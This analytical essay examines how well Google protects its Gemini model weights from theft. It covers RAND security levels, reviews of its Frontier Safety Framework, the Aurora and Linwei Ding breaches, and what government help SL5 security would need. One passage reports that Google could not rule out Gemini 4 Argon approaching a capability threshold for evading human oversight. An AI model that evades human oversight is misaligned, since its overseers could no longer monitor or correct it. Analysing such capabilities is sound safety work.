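Google does not appear to have published which RAND security level it meets, or any outside audit of how it protects its weights. It has a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed description of its defences would help an attacker. The case for keeping the level itself secret is weaker, although admitting to being at SL2 might encourage thieves.

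Most of what Google does publish concerns AI security in general. Its Secure AI Framework (2023) advises organisations on protecting AI systems and includes a questionnaire about their risks. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) lists the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace as certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Certification shows that an auditor found the required processes in place, but not that the weights have withstood an attempted theft.

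In version 1.0 of its framework, Google counted red-team tests, in which friendly testers attack a system, as ordinary industry practice. An outsider can learn from these tests only if she knows who attacked, how long they had and how far they got. Google does not seem to have released this information for the systems that hold Gemini's weights.

Google has more control over its hardware than most AI laboratories do. It designs the chips it trains Gemini on and runs them in its own data centres, so fewer outside companies have access to the systems that hold the weights.

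The reports on new Gemini models mainly show how much security Google's framework would recommend for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but no CCL, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices. Google responded by testing more often and bringing mitigations forward. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

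Google's findings on Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026, were more serious. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company as saying that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the first CCLs for cyber attacks and for weapons. It also could not rule this out for the Tracked Capability Level on evading human oversight. The word "approaching" matters because Google recommends Security Level 2+ for models that have reached those CCLs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is beginning to automate some components of the work. By Google's account, then, Argon does not yet warrant SL3 or SL4.

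Late in October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Carbon produced secure code more than twice as often as Argon in Google's tests. Carbon is probably at least as close to the cyber CCL as Argon is.

The 217-page Argon report has a chapter on "Safety and Security Mitigations", with sections on training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, control of AI agents and access for trusted users. None of these headings concerns the theft of weights. Google also brought in independent testers, but the sections on their work appear under the model's dangerous capabilities. Testing whether Argon would help a hacker does not show how well Google protects the model's weights.

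### What outside reviewers have rated

The published reviews of the framework share this limit, because their writers worked from documents and did not test Google's defences.

The harshest reviews concern version 1.0. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a 2024 blog review, agrees with an assessment Zach Stein-Perlman posted that May. The review calls the framework "weak and unambitious" and objects that Google listed levels of protection without a plan for when to apply them. Google partly addressed this objection in version 2.0 by matching security levels to capabilities. The review also places the major laboratories at level 0, the lowest on Google's old scale, and considers that far too low for the models of the time. The reviewer inferred this placement from Google's wording and had not inspected any laboratory.

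In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared version 3.0 with other companies' frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice, as part of the indicators for its AI Safety Index. It noted that Google did not specify the measures behind each RAND level. Anthropic, by comparison, had clearly defined which attackers its current security standard covered and which it did not. The criticism is fair, though clearer wording would not by itself make weights harder to steal. SaferAI, a French non-profit, also scores companies' risk management largely on what they publish.

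The most favourable review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes Security Level 2+ as a real improvement, particularly against insiders. It is less positive about the governance section, which does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may consult outsiders "as needed", but it does not commit to showing them any particular information. Anthropic has gone further by promising outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. A similar promise from Google, if it covered security, would let outside reviewers check a claim that the public now has to take on trust.

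These reviews are good evidence of how much Google has promised, but weak evidence of whether a spy could get in. Google could have excellent security and describe it vaguely, or write an exact standard and fail to meet it.

### How far laboratories are from SL5

The available estimates of laboratories' actual security come from specialists who know the industry. In February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3 (Ladish 2024, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). He worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart thought that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people who want to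 give American laboratories the option of SL5.

Both called these figures their own estimates, and neither gave one for Google. The figures are old enough that a laboratory that took the problem seriously could have moved up a level since, but SL5 is a long way from SL3. Ladish understood RAND's interim report to suggest that some of the necessary research could take as long as five years, though he said he did not know enough to judge whether this was right. Thiergart's group aimed for three years, but she thought the work had to happen in one or two.

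Some of that research concerns hardware. A modern phone has a separate security chip that protects its secrets even when an attacker controls the rest of the phone. Ladish, drawing on RAND, suggests developing something similar to guard model weights in data centres. He also guesses, without much confidence, that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget. Google can afford a large expense more easily than a start-up can, but the spending would still put it at a competitive disadvantage.

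Laboratories would also have to make their systems much simpler, because every additional program, supplier and connection gives an attacker another way in. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a laboratory at SL5 could still serve users at all. This is awkward for Google, which plans to offer Argon through its app, search engine and developer tools. A model that Google kept for its own research would be easier to isolate, and this could include an automated AI researcher, whose theft Google fears most.

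Ladish and Thiergart both think companies need government to reach SL5, but they are more hopeful about SL4. Ladish thought commercial incentives might lead some companies to reach it. Thiergart said that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires industry and government to build a solution together. If they are right, Google could probably meet even the highest recommendation in its own framework without the state, but it could still lose its weights to a top-priority state operation.

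### The case that Google is an exception

Estimates of how well most laboratories could protect their weights may be too low for Google, which was running one of the world's largest computer networks long before it trained a language model. Its analysts routinely track state hackers. *Google's quarterly report on adversarial use of AI for Q4 2025* (skybrian, 2026) excerpts an account of how groups linked to North Korea, Iran, China and Russia were using AI. Google's researchers also analysed an attack tool, sold to governments, that could take over an iPhone just by sending it a message. Ladish argues that the state has to be involved, but thinks most of the best defenders work at companies such as Google.

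Google can also use its own models for defence before anyone outside the company has them. According to Help Net Security, Google's Chrome team reported that Carbon was more than ten times better than another laboratory's large model at producing high-quality repairs. Google made that measurement itself, but even a much smaller advantage would help a company with so much software to repair. But attackers will also have capable models, and they need to find only one flaw that Google has missed.

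Google's size also counts against it, because its many employees, products and suppliers give an attacker many places to start. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$, which Ladish describes with slight exaggeration as a group of teenagers, stole source code from Microsoft and employees' passwords from Nvidia. The group first got into Nvidia by tricking people and needed no zero-days. Microsoft, like Google, has a large and experienced security organisation, so experience does not rule out this sort of failure.

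Skill with software is also of limited use against the methods that only a state can exploit fully. For example, a foreign intelligence service may try to get an agent hired at Google. Google presumably screens applicants more carefully than the average technology company, but its ability to find flaws in browsers does little to help it identify such an agent.

Google's wording in 2024 is a further reason for doubt. Version 1.0 labelled level 0 "status quo" and equated the next level with L3, which suggests that Google placed its existing security below L3. It is quite possible, though, that the label described the industry and that Google does the same things more thoroughly than other companies. For example, "multi-factor authentication" covers both a code sent by text message and a physical key, which is much harder to defeat, and Google has long used physical keys.

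Google is probably better protected than the typical laboratory that Ladish and Thiergart had in mind, perhaps by a whole level, which would put it at SL3 or in the lower part of SL4. Showing that it could reach SL5 alone would require evidence that it can stop a state's highest-priority operations, which a good reputation among companies does not provide.

### Two known breaches

In January 2010 Google announced that it had detected an attack from China the month before and had lost intellectual property. Researchers named the campaign Operation Aurora. The attackers used a zero-day vulnerability in Internet Explorer and targeted at least twenty other large companies. The New York Times later reported that the intruders had taken source code for the system that controls access to Google users' accounts.

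Aurora shows that a capable foreign group could reach some of Google's most sensitive files. It is weaker evidence about Google today, because the company has since rebuilt its internal network so that being connected to it no longer gives a computer any special trust. Source code is also far easier to copy unnoticed than the weights of a frontier model. A similar attack might still succeed, though, because attackers have had the same years to improve.

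The second case involved an insider, Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. He began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to US prosecutors, he copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. The first indictment covered more than 500 files, mainly about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The chip designs were company secrets, though Thiergart calls them "classified".

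Ding did not take model weights, as far as the charges show. His theft doesn't show that he could have, since the documents were much smaller and his job gave him a reason to open them. But his case is evidence against Google's defences at a lower security level than Aurora is, because SL3 should stop an insider and Google didn't notice one employee taking documents with a laptop for about a year. He also took knowledge that would help a rival build the machines to train its own models.

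Both cases are public because Google eventually noticed them. Ladish argues that most state attacks are never discovered, and he expects states have already stolen weights from some laboratory. He offers no specific evidence of such a theft, but the absence of a known theft from Google is only weak evidence against one.

A state could also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the weights. Google reports frequent attempts at "model extraction", in which someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. It attributes many of these attempts to private companies. Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop this as long as Google sells access to the model.

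### Which kinds of state help Google would need

The claim that Google needs the state for SL5 can mean several things, from an occasional warning to a government takeover.

The least intrusive help the state could give is intelligence. Google sees attacks on its own network and its customers, but a spy agency may know what a foreign service is planning or whom it has recruited. Google could receive warnings about such threats and keep full control of its models. Such cooperation has a precedent. In February 2010 The Washington Post reported that Google was arranging for the National Security Agency to help it analyse the Aurora attack.

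Vetting staff is harder to arrange. Ladish points out that employment law limits what a company may ask applicants, while a government has experience in screening people and catching spies. Thiergart thinks American security clearances are too slow for AI companies, and many of the engineers are not US citizens. Governments can also fail to protect the information they collect. Chinese hackers stole about 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including the intimate details that people disclose to get a clearance. Screening Ding when he was hired might not have caught him either, because the contacts with Chinese companies that prosecutors described began years after he joined. Google would need continued checks on the small number of people with access to the weights more than clearances for everyone.

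The case for state help is most convincing for testing. Google can hire skilled people to attack its systems, but they cannot legally plant a spy, threaten an employee or break into a supplier. Ladish argues that companies have the best defenders but governments have the best attackers, and that without those attackers nobody could tell whether a laboratory had reached SL5. An agency could run such tests under an agreement and report the flaws to Google. It might be tempted to withhold a few for its own use, so Google would want to agree on disclosure rules first.

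The US government's current testing, like the tests that Hassabis proposed, examines the model and not the company's defences. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google has voluntarily given the government early access to Argon. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the company as being "actively engaged" in the government's process for access before release.

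The state could also protect buildings, since good network security is of little use if armed men can carry off the hard drives. Thiergart suggests that it could reward laboratories that reach a certain security level with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. Google would have to accept inspections under these measures, but it would still own and run the laboratory.

Full state control is a much larger step. The best security argument for it is that a single national project would give foreign services fewer places to attack. With several competing laboratories, they can target the least secure one that has a comparable model. Ladish finds this persuasive enough to consider partial nationalisation, but he worries about a government monopoly on such a powerful technology. He also does not want officials to handle security alone, because foreign hackers have breached government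 agencies too. Because governments pay less than technology companies and know less about AI systems, a state-run project would still have to rely on engineers from Google and its competitors to protect the weights.
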